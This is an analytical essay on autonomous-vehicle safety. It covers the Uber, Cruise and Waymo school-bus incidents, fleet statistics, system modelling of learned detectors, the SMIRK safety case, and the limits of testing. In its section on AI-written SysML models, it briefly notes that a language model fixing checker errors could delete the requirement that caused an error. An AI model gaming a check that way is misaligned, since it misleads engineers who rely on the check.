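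Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The brake prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and Volvo was testing its own product. Still, Uber had removed one safeguard without fully replacing it, at a time when it had no safety division or formal safety plan.

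The Tempe crash is weaker evidence about machine learning than people often assume. The unstable classifications are typical of learned perception, and no one could have predicted their exact sequence. But the rules that discarded the tracking history and delayed braking were ordinary design decisions that established methods can examine. Uber didn't use those methods properly, so the crash provides little evidence of how well they would have worked.

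### San Francisco, 2023

The worst failure in the Cruise crash came after the collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The taxi was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it drove on towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet.

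Clearing the road after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. But the rule needed an exception for when someone might be under the car. Bystanders would have expected a human driver to find out where the woman was before moving. Systems-theoretic process analysis suits this problem well because it looks for commands that are unsafe in context. "Drive away after a collision" is an obvious command to examine, and a track test with a dummy trapped under the car could have checked the analysis.

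California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. The company recalled its software so that its cars would remain stationary after such a crash.

The Cruise failure is harder to fix with written rules than the delayed brake in Tempe. A programmer can write "stay still if a person may be under the car", but the software must still infer from sensor data whether someone is there. If the car stays still after every collision, it will sometimes leave passengers stranded in fast traffic. To weigh that risk against the risk of moving with a person underneath, designers need to know how often the software misclassifies a collision.

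### The school buses

In the United States, a stopped school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm while children get on and off. Drivers in Texas must stop and wait until the bus moves again, as NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* explains. Children therefore cross in front of the bus expecting traffic to stay stopped.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped beside a school bus in Atlanta. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and away along the other side. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an inquiry, described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By then, Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. Partly because of that mileage, NHTSA judged that similar incidents had very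 likely happened before.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its software had long included a feature to stop its cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on.

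The update introduced errors in situations that the old version had handled correctly. The new prediction method may well have been better overall, and the feature for priority vehicles had caused no such trouble before, but together they made the car leave when it should have waited. The specification should have ranked the two duties, because "do not obstruct a bus" and "do not pass a stopped school bus" can conflict whenever children are getting on. Waymo's fix in effect ranked them by no longer putting the first above the second.

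Engineers usually guard against such faults by rerunning old tests after every change. Waymo could have simulated stopped school buses with the new release and checked that the car waited until the stop arm folded in. Playing back a recorded encounter might not be enough, since the recording no longer applies once the new software moves the car differently. Waymo may have run such tests before the release, but its recall report mentions validation only for the fix.

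Waymo caught the fault by monitoring its fleet. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing school buses and identified the cause. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next scheduled release, and by 17 November all the affected cars had it. Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

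### After the software fix

The violations continued, and by late November Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place, and in one of those five a student was still in the road. Some of these cars may not yet have had the correction, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet. But the district's count had risen to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

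There were also signs of more than one cause. In the fault Waymo described, a car stops or slows for a bus and then sets off too soon, but some of the videos NewsNation describes show cars driving past a bus's first stop arm, halting abruptly beside the bus and then passing the second. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of these happened before the August release, it cannot have caused them.

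The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

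The software stopped the car and requested help, as one would want of a system with bounded uncertainty, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. Testing the assistants should have exposed this weakness. A company could show them recorded scenes, including buses with faint or partly hidden lights, and measure how often they answer correctly under time pressure. Suppose, for illustration, that assistants wrongly answer "No" in one case in 500 and that cars send 1,000 queries about buses a week. Two cars a week would then drive on when they should wait. The software could also require a second opinion whenever a "No" contradicts its own reading of the lights.

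In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how often each car had met a stopped school bus, on what criteria the software or a remote assistant could let a car proceed, how the software detected such buses, and what tests Waymo had done. Any assessor would want these answers before approving a car, but the fleet had already driven more than 100 million miles when NHTSA asked for them.

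In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

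Most of the incidents came after the fix, but the weekly rate may still have fallen. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo finished replacing it, and the period since then is much longer. The later incidents do show that the fix didn't end the problem. NHTSA now has to establish whether the fix failed, or whether it worked and other causes remained.

### Averages over whole fleets

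*Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports a claim Waymo made while announcing the recall. By the company's own figures, its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Checking this means comparing the fleet's crashes per mile with those of human drivers, and the difficult part is choosing what to count.

A fleet's crash rate should be compared with that of human drivers on similar streets, at similar times and in similar weather. A fleet that works mainly in warm cities should not get credit for avoiding icy country roads. But pedestrians are far more common in cities than on motorways, so a comparison with national figures could also be unfair to the fleet. Reporting differs too, because people often settle a minor bump without telling anyone, while an automated car records it. This makes human drivers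 seem safer than they are. The problem is smaller for serious injuries, but these are also much rarer.

Small crash counts also make comparisons with human drivers imprecise. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fleet had five pedestrian injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 60. The human rate would be twelve times the fleet's. But a fleet with a true long-run average of anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7 crashes over that distance could plausibly have had five by chance, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 5 to 37, treating the human rate as known exactly. The fleet would almost certainly be safer than human drivers, but how much safer would be uncertain. The uncertainty is much greater for deaths, which are rarer.

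Waymo's crash-rate claim, even if exactly right, does not cover the school bus incidents, because none of them involved a collision. Suppose the fleet meets 4,000 stopped school buses a week, which fits Waymo's statement that it handles thousands. If it passes one in a thousand illegally, and one in a thousand of those passes injures a child, the average wait for the first injury is 250 weeks, or nearly five years. For most of that time, the fleet's crash record would look the same as that of a fleet that never passed a bus illegally.

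The average also covers software that may no longer be in use. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and the release that caused the trouble came out in August, so none of those miles could have shown how the new version would behave.

Uber's record before Tempe was misleading in a similar way. Its test cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents with the system driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The Uber car struck something in only two, and in one of these the operator had taken over and steered into a parked car. An assessor reading that list might reasonably have worried about the cars being hit from behind, but would have found nothing in it about the system repeatedly losing a pedestrian's tracking history.

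A system's good record in one place may not carry over to another. The National Academies describe a racing drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily outflew drones of this kind.

Epic, which supplies record systems to many American hospitals, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients. The model was much worse at predicting which patients would develop sepsis than Epic had reported, and it missed most of the cases. Epic disputed the findings and later revised the model. A hospital considering such a model needs to know how well it works on the hospital's own patients and under the hospital's own definition of sepsis, which it cannot learn from the developer's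 average.

### Whether the average or the surprise matters more

Waymo's critics and defenders tend to address different questions. The Austin school district wanted Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the district asked Waymo to stay off the roads when children travel to and from school, and that the company refused. Waymo answered that there had been no collisions and that it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

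There is a serious argument for Waymo's refusal to pause its cars during school travel if the aim is to limit the total number of injuries. Suppose its cars really do injure pedestrians at a twelfth of the human rate, and that a pause would shift a tenth of their miles to human drivers. If the fleet's current rate is 1, the rate over the same trips would become 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1. Pedestrian injuries on those trips would more than double, to prevent violations that had so far injured nobody.

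But the calculation is valid only if the factor of twelve holds near schools at eight in the morning, where the cars have a known fault and the pedestrians are children. It also leaves out remedies other than a pause. Waymo could keep its cars away from bus stops at certain times, or have them wait for a second assistant's answer before passing any bus. These measures would take away far fewer miles of driving than a pause. They are possible only because someone noticed the pattern, so it is worth looking for such patterns even when the average is good.

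A regulator should usually give more weight to a surprising failure than to a system's average safety record. One faulty release can put the same error into thousands of cars within weeks, and a regulator can demand its removal without giving up the benefits of the rest of the system. NHTSA, for example, opened an inquiry over a single incident that injured no one. The average still matters when a regulator decides how strongly to act, since grounding a fleet that is much safer than human drivers could do harm. Arizona could not have weighed either in 2018, because state bodies told investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies testing there, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

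A fleet operator needs the average safety record to decide whether the service is safe enough to expand. It should watch for surprises most closely just after an update, when that average is least informative. It also has a commercial reason to watch, because one crash can end a programme. Uber closed its Tempe operation two months after a crash killed a woman, and Cruise lost its driverless permits within weeks of a crash.

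A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a human driver should care mainly about the average risk, ideally for trips like hers, because a rare fault adds little to the risk of a single ride. The child at the bus stop does not choose the car or benefit from the ride, and she relies on one behaviour, the car staying where it is. She cannot tell from a low overall injury rate whether it is safe to step out. In Atlanta, the schools responded by urging bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a stop, so people who had no part in creating the fault now do some of the work of managing it.

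It is also hard to know how many more unexpected failures there will be. In December 2025, Waymo's taxis froze and blocked traffic in San Francisco when a power failure put out the traffic lights (Lung and Carlson, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, 2026). In May 2026, the company filed another recall because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Studying the school-bus fault in detail would not have helped an engineer predict either problem.

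### What gets counted

Because nobody investigates when a car brakes in time, accident reports can show how systems fail but not how often, or what share of failures comes from learned components. The Tempe crash, the Cruise crash and the school bus cases all involved a programmed rule that worked badly with uncertain information about the surroundings. Such failures may be typical of automated cars, or they may be easier to explain in a report than a network that misses a pedestrian.

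The number of recorded violations depends on how a city monitors them. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing traffic, so the district could document each case. A city without such cameras might have just as many violations and report none. Waymo's safety chief pointed out that human drivers had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year in Austin, and the district had mailed over 6,700 citations in the months after August 2025. Waymo had two dozen violations, but Austin has far more human drivers than driverless taxis. A fair comparison requires the number of times each group encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA has asked Waymo for its number, but nobody seems to have one for human drivers.

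Comparisons with human drivers can also leave out the most important decision, such as how fast to drive before a hazard appears. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Blad reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car reacted much better than a person could have. But the comparison starts with both drivers already in the same situation. It was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby (NHTSA, 2026). A careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph before the child appeared. NHTSA's investigation covers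 how the car is supposed to behave near schools as well as how it reacted.

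## Attempts to describe learned components in system models and hazard analyses

The rules that failed in Tempe, San Francisco and Austin were written down before any car followed them, so a careful reviewer could have found at least some of the faults on paper. Engineers do this kind of review on a model of the system, written in a system modelling language. It is easy to include a learned detector's connections to the camera and the brake in such a model, but nobody has a good way to describe when the detector will miss someone.

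### The detector in SysML v2

SysML v2 is a standard language for modelling systems, published by the Object Management Group, an industry body. Engineers can write a model as text or draw it as diagrams. They define each kind of thing once and use that definition wherever the thing occurs, so a model of a car with two identical cameras contains one definition of a camera and two uses of it.

A model of the emergency brake might have three parts: a camera, the pedestrian detector and a brake controller. The camera has a port that sends images, and the detector has a port that accepts them. The detector performs one action, which turns an image into a list of pedestrians and their positions. The controller has two states, waiting and braking, and switches to braking when the list includes someone on a collision course. A requirement might be that the detector finds at least 99 percent of pedestrians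 within 50 metres, and a constraint might limit its processing time to a tenth of a second per image. The engineer links each requirement to the part that must meet it.

Such a model is useful even though it contains no machine learning. A state diagram of Uber's software would have made the one-second wait between "emergency" and "braking" hard to overlook.

Training data is harder to represent in a system model. Engineers can record the image collection's name, size and date, but nothing in the system model connects these entries to the detector's behaviour. If they removed half of the night images, every diagram would still be valid. Error rates are also difficult to represent. An attribute such as "miss rate: 1 percent" is an average, and engineers can add separate rates for day and night, but they cannot measure a rate for every combination of conditions. Retraining is even harder to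 represent because it can change the detector's behaviour without changing any part, port or connection. If an update moved the misses from night to day, only the version number in the system model would change.

Running tests from the system model would add some of the missing behaviour. *Automated SysML-Based Verification of Discipline-Specific Models* (Marley and Ji, 2026) describes a process in which a test case in the system model runs a separate simulation and returns the result to the requirement it checks. Earlier work had mostly checked performance figures, but Marley and Ji also checked the order and timing of events. They got the process to work with two vendors' tools, using the older SysML v1 because tools for version 2 were still immature. The process would suit the brake controller, since a test could confirm that braking follows a detection within a tenth of a second. It would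 suit the detector less, because the detector's requirement concerns a rate over thousands of images and a single run is little evidence of that rate.

Carmakers often buy detectors from suppliers, so the two companies' system models must fit together. In *Cross-Organizational SysML Model Integration*, Li, Brix and Husung (2026) asked 29 people who work with system models to rate eight kinds of integration problem. Respondents rated conflicts over names and meanings worst, with about two-thirds giving them 4 or 5 out of 5. Missing links between requirements and other elements came second. The sample is small, but conflicts over names and meanings matter a great deal for a detector. If the supplier's definition of "pedestrian" excludes someone pushing a bicycle and the carmaker's includes them, the two models can connect without error and still describe different braking behaviour.

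### Adding uncertainty to the model

*Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (Zhang, Li and Yue, 2026) extends SysML v2 with a vocabulary for uncertainty that the Object Management Group had published separately. The extension lets an engineer mark part of a model as a belief that someone holds and attach uncertainties to it. She labels each uncertainty by what is uncertain (whether something happens, for example, or when), whether it is epistemic or aleatoric, and how much it could be reduced by more knowledge. She also names its source, such as missing information or a sensor that measures too coarsely.

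One of their examples is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The radar may be blocked, so the model includes two transitions from the decision software's waiting state. If the radar is clear, a signal arrives and the software decides whether to speed up or slow down. If the radar is blocked, the software keeps waiting, and the engineer attaches a high-impact collision risk to this outcome. Both transitions have the labels "epistemic", "random" and "partially reducible".

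A reviewer who reads this model will almost certainly ask what the car does while its radar is blocked. Zhang and colleagues tried the extension on seven cases from the literature and conclude that it can express the uncertainties in them. They add that tracing uncertainty from one part of a system to the next, which would be the most valuable use, still needs evidence. They wrote the models themselves, so the cases can't show whether the extension would help other engineers find more hazards.

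A blocked radar is easier to model than a weak detector because an engineer can anticipate it. The engineer could add "misses people in dark clothing" to the detector's model, correctly labelled, but only after someone had noticed the problem. The modelling language can also include measurements, but someone has to make them first.

### Hazard analysis when nothing is broken

Failure mode and effects analysis works well for faults such as a broken camera cable, which leaves the detector without images and the car unable to brake automatically. But when the detector misses a woman in a dark coat, every part is working as built. An analyst can still record "reports no pedestrian" as the failure and "car does not brake" as the effect. She can list darkness, partial cover and unusual clothing as causes, but she must also add "unknown", and nobody can estimate how often an unknown cause occurs.

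Systems-theoretic process analysis, which does not assume that a part has failed, reveals a little more. The analyst finds that the controller may withhold the "brake" command because the detector has sent it an empty list. This is useful because it may lead her to require that the car also slow down when its radar reports an unidentified object ahead. But the analysis stops at the detector's output, because the network has no inner parts with separate jobs that she could examine in the same way.

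Confiance.ai, a French research programme, avoided this difficulty by modelling the engineers' work instead of the detector. It adapted Capella, an open-source modelling tool based on the Arcadia method, to describe the activities involved in building a trustworthy AI system and how they fit together. Engineers can use such a model to find that nobody is assigned to collect night images, but not to predict how a detector trained on those images will behave. When the programme's engineers described the work, the model did not yet cover every stage of development. They had tried individual methods on separate cases, but had not tried a whole sequence of methods on a single case.

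### From lists of conditions to causes

Most descriptions of a car's surroundings are lists of conditions. ISO 34503 gives manufacturers a common vocabulary for the road types, weather and traffic in an operational design domain, and ASAM OpenODD is an industry format meant to make such descriptions readable by software. Both help manufacturers state the conditions in which a car may drive, but they do not relate those conditions to the car's behaviour.

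A list of permitted conditions might include rain and exclude ice, but an engineer could not learn from it that the detector must find pedestrians almost twice as far away in the rain as on a dry road. A car travelling at speed *v* on a road with friction coefficient *μ* needs a distance of about *v*²/(2*μg*) to stop, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 kilometres an hour, this is 14 metres on a dry road with *μ* = 0.7, 25 metres on a wet one with *μ* = 0.4, and 98 metres on ice with *μ* = 0.1.

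Rain also makes pedestrians harder to see. A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram in which arrows connect conditions, and each condition has a table of its probabilities given the conditions that point to it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a tenth of encounters with pedestrians happen in rain, that half of those are on roads slippery enough for the car to need 25 metres to stop, and that the detector finds the pedestrian too late to stop within 25 metres in 20 percent of encounters in rain and 2 percent in dry weather. Slippery roads then occur in 5 percent of all encounters and late detection in 3.8 percent. An engineer who treated them as unrelated would multiply these figures and expect both in 0.19 percent of encounters. A network with arrows from rain to both gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1 percent, more than five times as high.

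A Bayesian network fitted to driving records can still mislead an engineer who wants to predict the effect of changing how a car drives. Drivers slow down in heavy rain, so the records might show more collisions per encounter among slower cars, even though speeding up would not make them safer. A causal model also states which conditions cause which. It would include rain as a cause of both slow driving and slippery roads, and higher speed as a cause of longer stopping distances. The engineer could then calculate that limiting the car to 40 kilometres an hour on wet roads would cut the stopping distance from 25 metres to 16.

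The arrow from friction to stopping distance is based on a formula that will still hold for next year's car. An engineer can also draw an arrow from rain to missed pedestrians, but without such a formula, she has to measure its strength by testing one particular network, and may have to measure it again after each round of training.

### SMIRK, a brake with a published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed the whole process for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, and published the code, images, requirements, test results and safety argument. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

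When SMIRK's radar reports an object that the car will reach in less than four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a detector, a neural network with about 7.5 million adjustable numbers. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. It compresses and rebuilds that part of the image, and rejects the detection if the rebuilt version is a poor match. A few written rules then screen out impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

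The team kept the operational design domain very small. SMIRK drives at up to 70 kilometres an hour on a rural road in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

A hazard workshop identified two dangers, missing a pedestrian and braking needlessly. The group rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easy to control, because the driver can still brake, and needless braking as almost impossible for the driver to control. Rating a missed pedestrian as easy to control is reasonable if an attentive driver has almost four seconds left, but wrong if a child steps out ten metres ahead, which is when an emergency brake is most valuable.

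The team derived a general requirement from these hazards: SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They then set numerical targets for the detector, but did not derive them from the hazards. Borg and colleagues took the 93 percent accuracy target from a worked example in AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on safety cases for machine learning, and adapted or added others with the help of earlier papers. They then confirmed that SMIRK could meet the targets. None of these steps explains why the detector may miss 7 percent of nearby pedestrians but not 8 percent.

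The team generated its data by rendering eight human figures in 616 scenarios each and five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, in 20 scenarios each. They trained the detector on three of the figures: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in business dress. Engineers from another company, who had not worked on the detector, then tested it on a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker, none of whom had appeared in the training data or the developers' own tests.

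| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% as first written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

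Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but the last row makes this doubtful. The requirement is that 99 percent of sequences have no more than one miss, so at most 1 percent may fail. The team instead compared the result with a limit of 3 percent, which SMIRK meets even though it exceeds the 1 percent allowed by its own specification.

Adding the anomaly detector raised the number of missed images within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, although there were too many false detections without it. The developers' own tests, which used two other figures, had not revealed this problem because misses rose only from 173 to 193.

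According to the published breakdown by type of pedestrian, 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses were images of the road worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the businesswoman. The training figures wore casual and business clothes, which probably explains why the anomaly detector so often rejected a man dressed for road work. All the extra misses were within 50 metres. Each figure went through the same scenarios, so about 30,000 of the images in that range should have shown the road worker. SMIRK missed him in nearly 2,600 of them, or more than 8 percent, which is above the limit of 7 percent. Borg and colleagues repeated the calculation for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and found that SMIRK easily met the limits. Their log of known errors includes partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the anomaly detector's poor performance at close range, but not the road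 worker.

Once SMIRK has rejected an object as an anomaly, it keeps treating that object as one whatever later images contain, so if it wrongly rejects a road worker, the car won't brake for him.

The team also tested the complete braking system in 25 scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, distance, speed and direction. SMIRK began to brake in all 25 as soon as the radar reported a collision course, and it never braked for a plain shape. The road worker appeared in four of the scenarios, which is too few to reveal a problem that affects one image in twelve.

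The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios, and both count as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start braking. In one, a woman 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and had slowed only to 15.99 when it hit her. The car had about a second to brake, and a second of hard braking should remove several metres per second, so something must have delayed the brakes. The radar may have reported her late. The team's measurements would not show this, because the team started timing only when the radar reported her.

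Borg and colleagues report other limits. Simulated scenes contain only what someone puts in them, so SMIRK has been exposed to very few objects other than pedestrians. All the human figures share one radar signature. The industrial partners were reluctant to be named on anything that might imply liability, so the team removed most of the record of who contributed what, which made the published evidence harder to trace.

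The team was still right to publish everything. The problem with the road worker is visible only because the team released results for each group as well as the averages, which few manufacturers do. But although the safety case followed recognised guidance and went through formal inspections and independent testing, its conclusion does not account for a weakness that appears in its own figures.

### ARIA's more general language

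The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a more ambitious modelling language through a £59 million programme, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. In its thesis of May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wants a common mathematical foundation on which people and AI agents can combine many existing kinds of model. It should cover software that runs in discrete steps, cars that move continuously, chance events and neural networks. It should also handle "Knightian" uncertainty, for which nobody can give a probability. An engineer modelling the detector could then leave the rate of unknown kinds of miss open instead of inventing a number.

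A specification in this language might set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For the emergency brake, that could mean a limit on how many more people the car injures with the brake than without it. A certificate would then provide evidence that the system meets the specification, and this evidence would be much easier to check than to find. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists more than 20 teams working on the theory, which is intended to result in a dissertation-length definition of the languages.

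Besides the toolkit, ARIA originally planned to give £18 million to one organisation to develop AI that could use the tools, and to demonstrate the results in physical systems such as energy networks. It cancelled the AI development in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He said companies would probably soon develop the abilities he needed anyway, and that he more likely than not would have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the money to the toolkit. It later also dropped a second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its main concern.

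Dalrymple said that information technology gives faster feedback, and that AI makes the threat of attacks on critical infrastructure more urgent. Ammann adds that governments are now less likely to agree soon on the kind of mathematical gatekeeper originally planned for the programme. ARIA does not cite difficulty in modelling physical systems as a reason for the change, but the change makes the programme less informative about emergency brakes. A model of a firewall's surroundings can be nearly complete because people have defined the formats of the messages it handles, whereas a street contains things nobody has defined. ARIA is letting its existing projects on physical systems finish, and Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to transport and medical devices.

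### Models written by AI

Building detailed models takes a lot of skilled work, and AI might now do much of it. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which four language models each translated 151 system descriptions into SysML v2. A commercial checker accepted 51 percent of the 604 first attempts. The researchers then returned the checker's error messages to the language model for correction, repeating this until all 604 passed.

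This solves a problem, because engineers can't use a model that their tools can't open. But LaVoie and colleagues say they studied only conformance. The checker looks only for faults such as undefined names and mismatched types, so it would accept a model of the wrong system if the model had no such faults. A language model could also remove an error by deleting the requirement that caused it.

*Automated Semantic Fault Localization in INCOSE SysML v2* (Al-Shami, Vepsäläinen and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of the faults that automated checkers miss. A system model can pass these checks even if it connects a fuel line to an electrical socket or gives a mass in volts. The team took 256 correct models and deliberately broke rules about which connections and units make physical sense, creating 1,402 faulty models that still passed. They then trained small language models to find and repair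 the faults, and the rate of successful repairs rose from under 3 percent to over 91 percent.

That figure probably overstates how well the method would work on engineers' own mistakes, because the team used the same rules to create the faults and to guide the repairs, and 93 percent of the faults were bad connections. The worst mistakes in a model of the emergency brake would not break any rule of physics. For example, the model might wrongly assume that the driver can control the situation when the system misses a pedestrian, or set a limit of 3 percent where the specification allows 1 percent. Checking units would not catch either mistake.

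AI is therefore more useful for writing models and checking their form than for deciding whether they are right. Practitioners seem to agree. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 83 percent wanted AI to assist, with mandatory human verification, 17 percent wanted it only to make suggestions, and nobody chose a highly automated process. They gave their highest ratings to AI that analyses models and finds inconsistencies. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to examine these with particular care. If AI also makes models longer and faster to produce, that examination could become the slowest part of the work.

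### Size and truth

A common objection to detailed models is that they become too large to manage. SMIRK supports this objection, because a system that brakes for one pedestrian on one kind of road in perfect weather needed 34 separate pieces of safety evidence. Each new condition also multiplies the number of possible scenarios. The team reduced 2,430 combinations to 25 by requiring only that every pair of values occur together at least once. This catches faults that depend on two conditions, such as a child and a fast car, but may miss faults that also require a third, such as a low sun.

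Bayesian networks partly solve this problem. A full table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no conditions needs 1,048,575 numbers, but a Bayesian network needs at most 160 if each condition depends directly on no more than three others. A car's surroundings may well be this simple, since rain affects the road and the light but has little to do with which hand a pedestrian uses to hold an umbrella. However, the detector's misses may depend on all 20 conditions in combination, and then the probability table for misses again needs more than a million numbers, even if the surroundings are simple to model. The engineer can assume a simpler pattern, but then she has to test that assumption on the detector itself.

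The other objection, that nobody can prove a model matches the world, is correct, because a proof connects one description to another and a street is not a description. But it applies equally to anti-lock brakes, and engineers use models of brakes every day. The formula for stopping distance ignores tyre temperature and loose gravel, yet it is useful because people have measured how large its errors tend to be and in which conditions.

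It is fair to hold a model of a detector to the same standard, but the standard is much harder to meet. If a car takes 30 metres to stop where its model predicted 20, its software can detect and record the error. But when a detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, the car drives on and usually records nothing unusual.

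## How much testing can establish about rare failures

An engineer who cannot model when a detector will miss a pedestrian can still test it on pedestrians and count the misses. This works well when failures are common. A few hundred encounters are enough to reveal a detector that misses one pedestrian in twenty. But a safety-critical system must fail far less often, and the lower the failure rate, the longer a test without failures must run to demonstrate it.

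### No failures in *n* hours

If a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of *λ* failures an hour, the probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*λn*). A long run without failures is unlikely if *λ* is high, so statisticians usually reject any rate that gives the observed run a probability below 5 percent. Setting e^(−*λn*) = 0.05 gives *λn* = ln 20, or about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n* an hour.

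To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take about 342 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the total testing time needed rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

Human drivers crash much more often than once in a billion hours, so showing that a car is as safe as they are takes less time. The web page *Driving to Safety*, based on a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, lists crash rates for human drivers in two countries. The last column applies the 3/*n* limit to these rates.

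| Event | Average distance between events | Distance a car must drive without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, US (2013) | 526,000 miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Injury, US (2013) | 1.3 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Death, US (2013) | 92 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Crash, Germany (2019) | 281,000 km | 840,000 km |
| Injury, Germany (2019) | 1.9 million km | 5.8 million km |
| Death, Germany (2019) | 250 million km | 750 million km |

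The required test distance depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Under a narrower definition, by which German drivers had a collision only once every 3.85 million kilometres, the car would need to drive about 11.6 million kilometres without one.

Waymo's fleet was adding two million miles a week in 2025. At that rate, 275 million miles would take less than three years. A large fleet can therefore cover that distance, but only by driving among the public before anyone knows whether it is safe enough.

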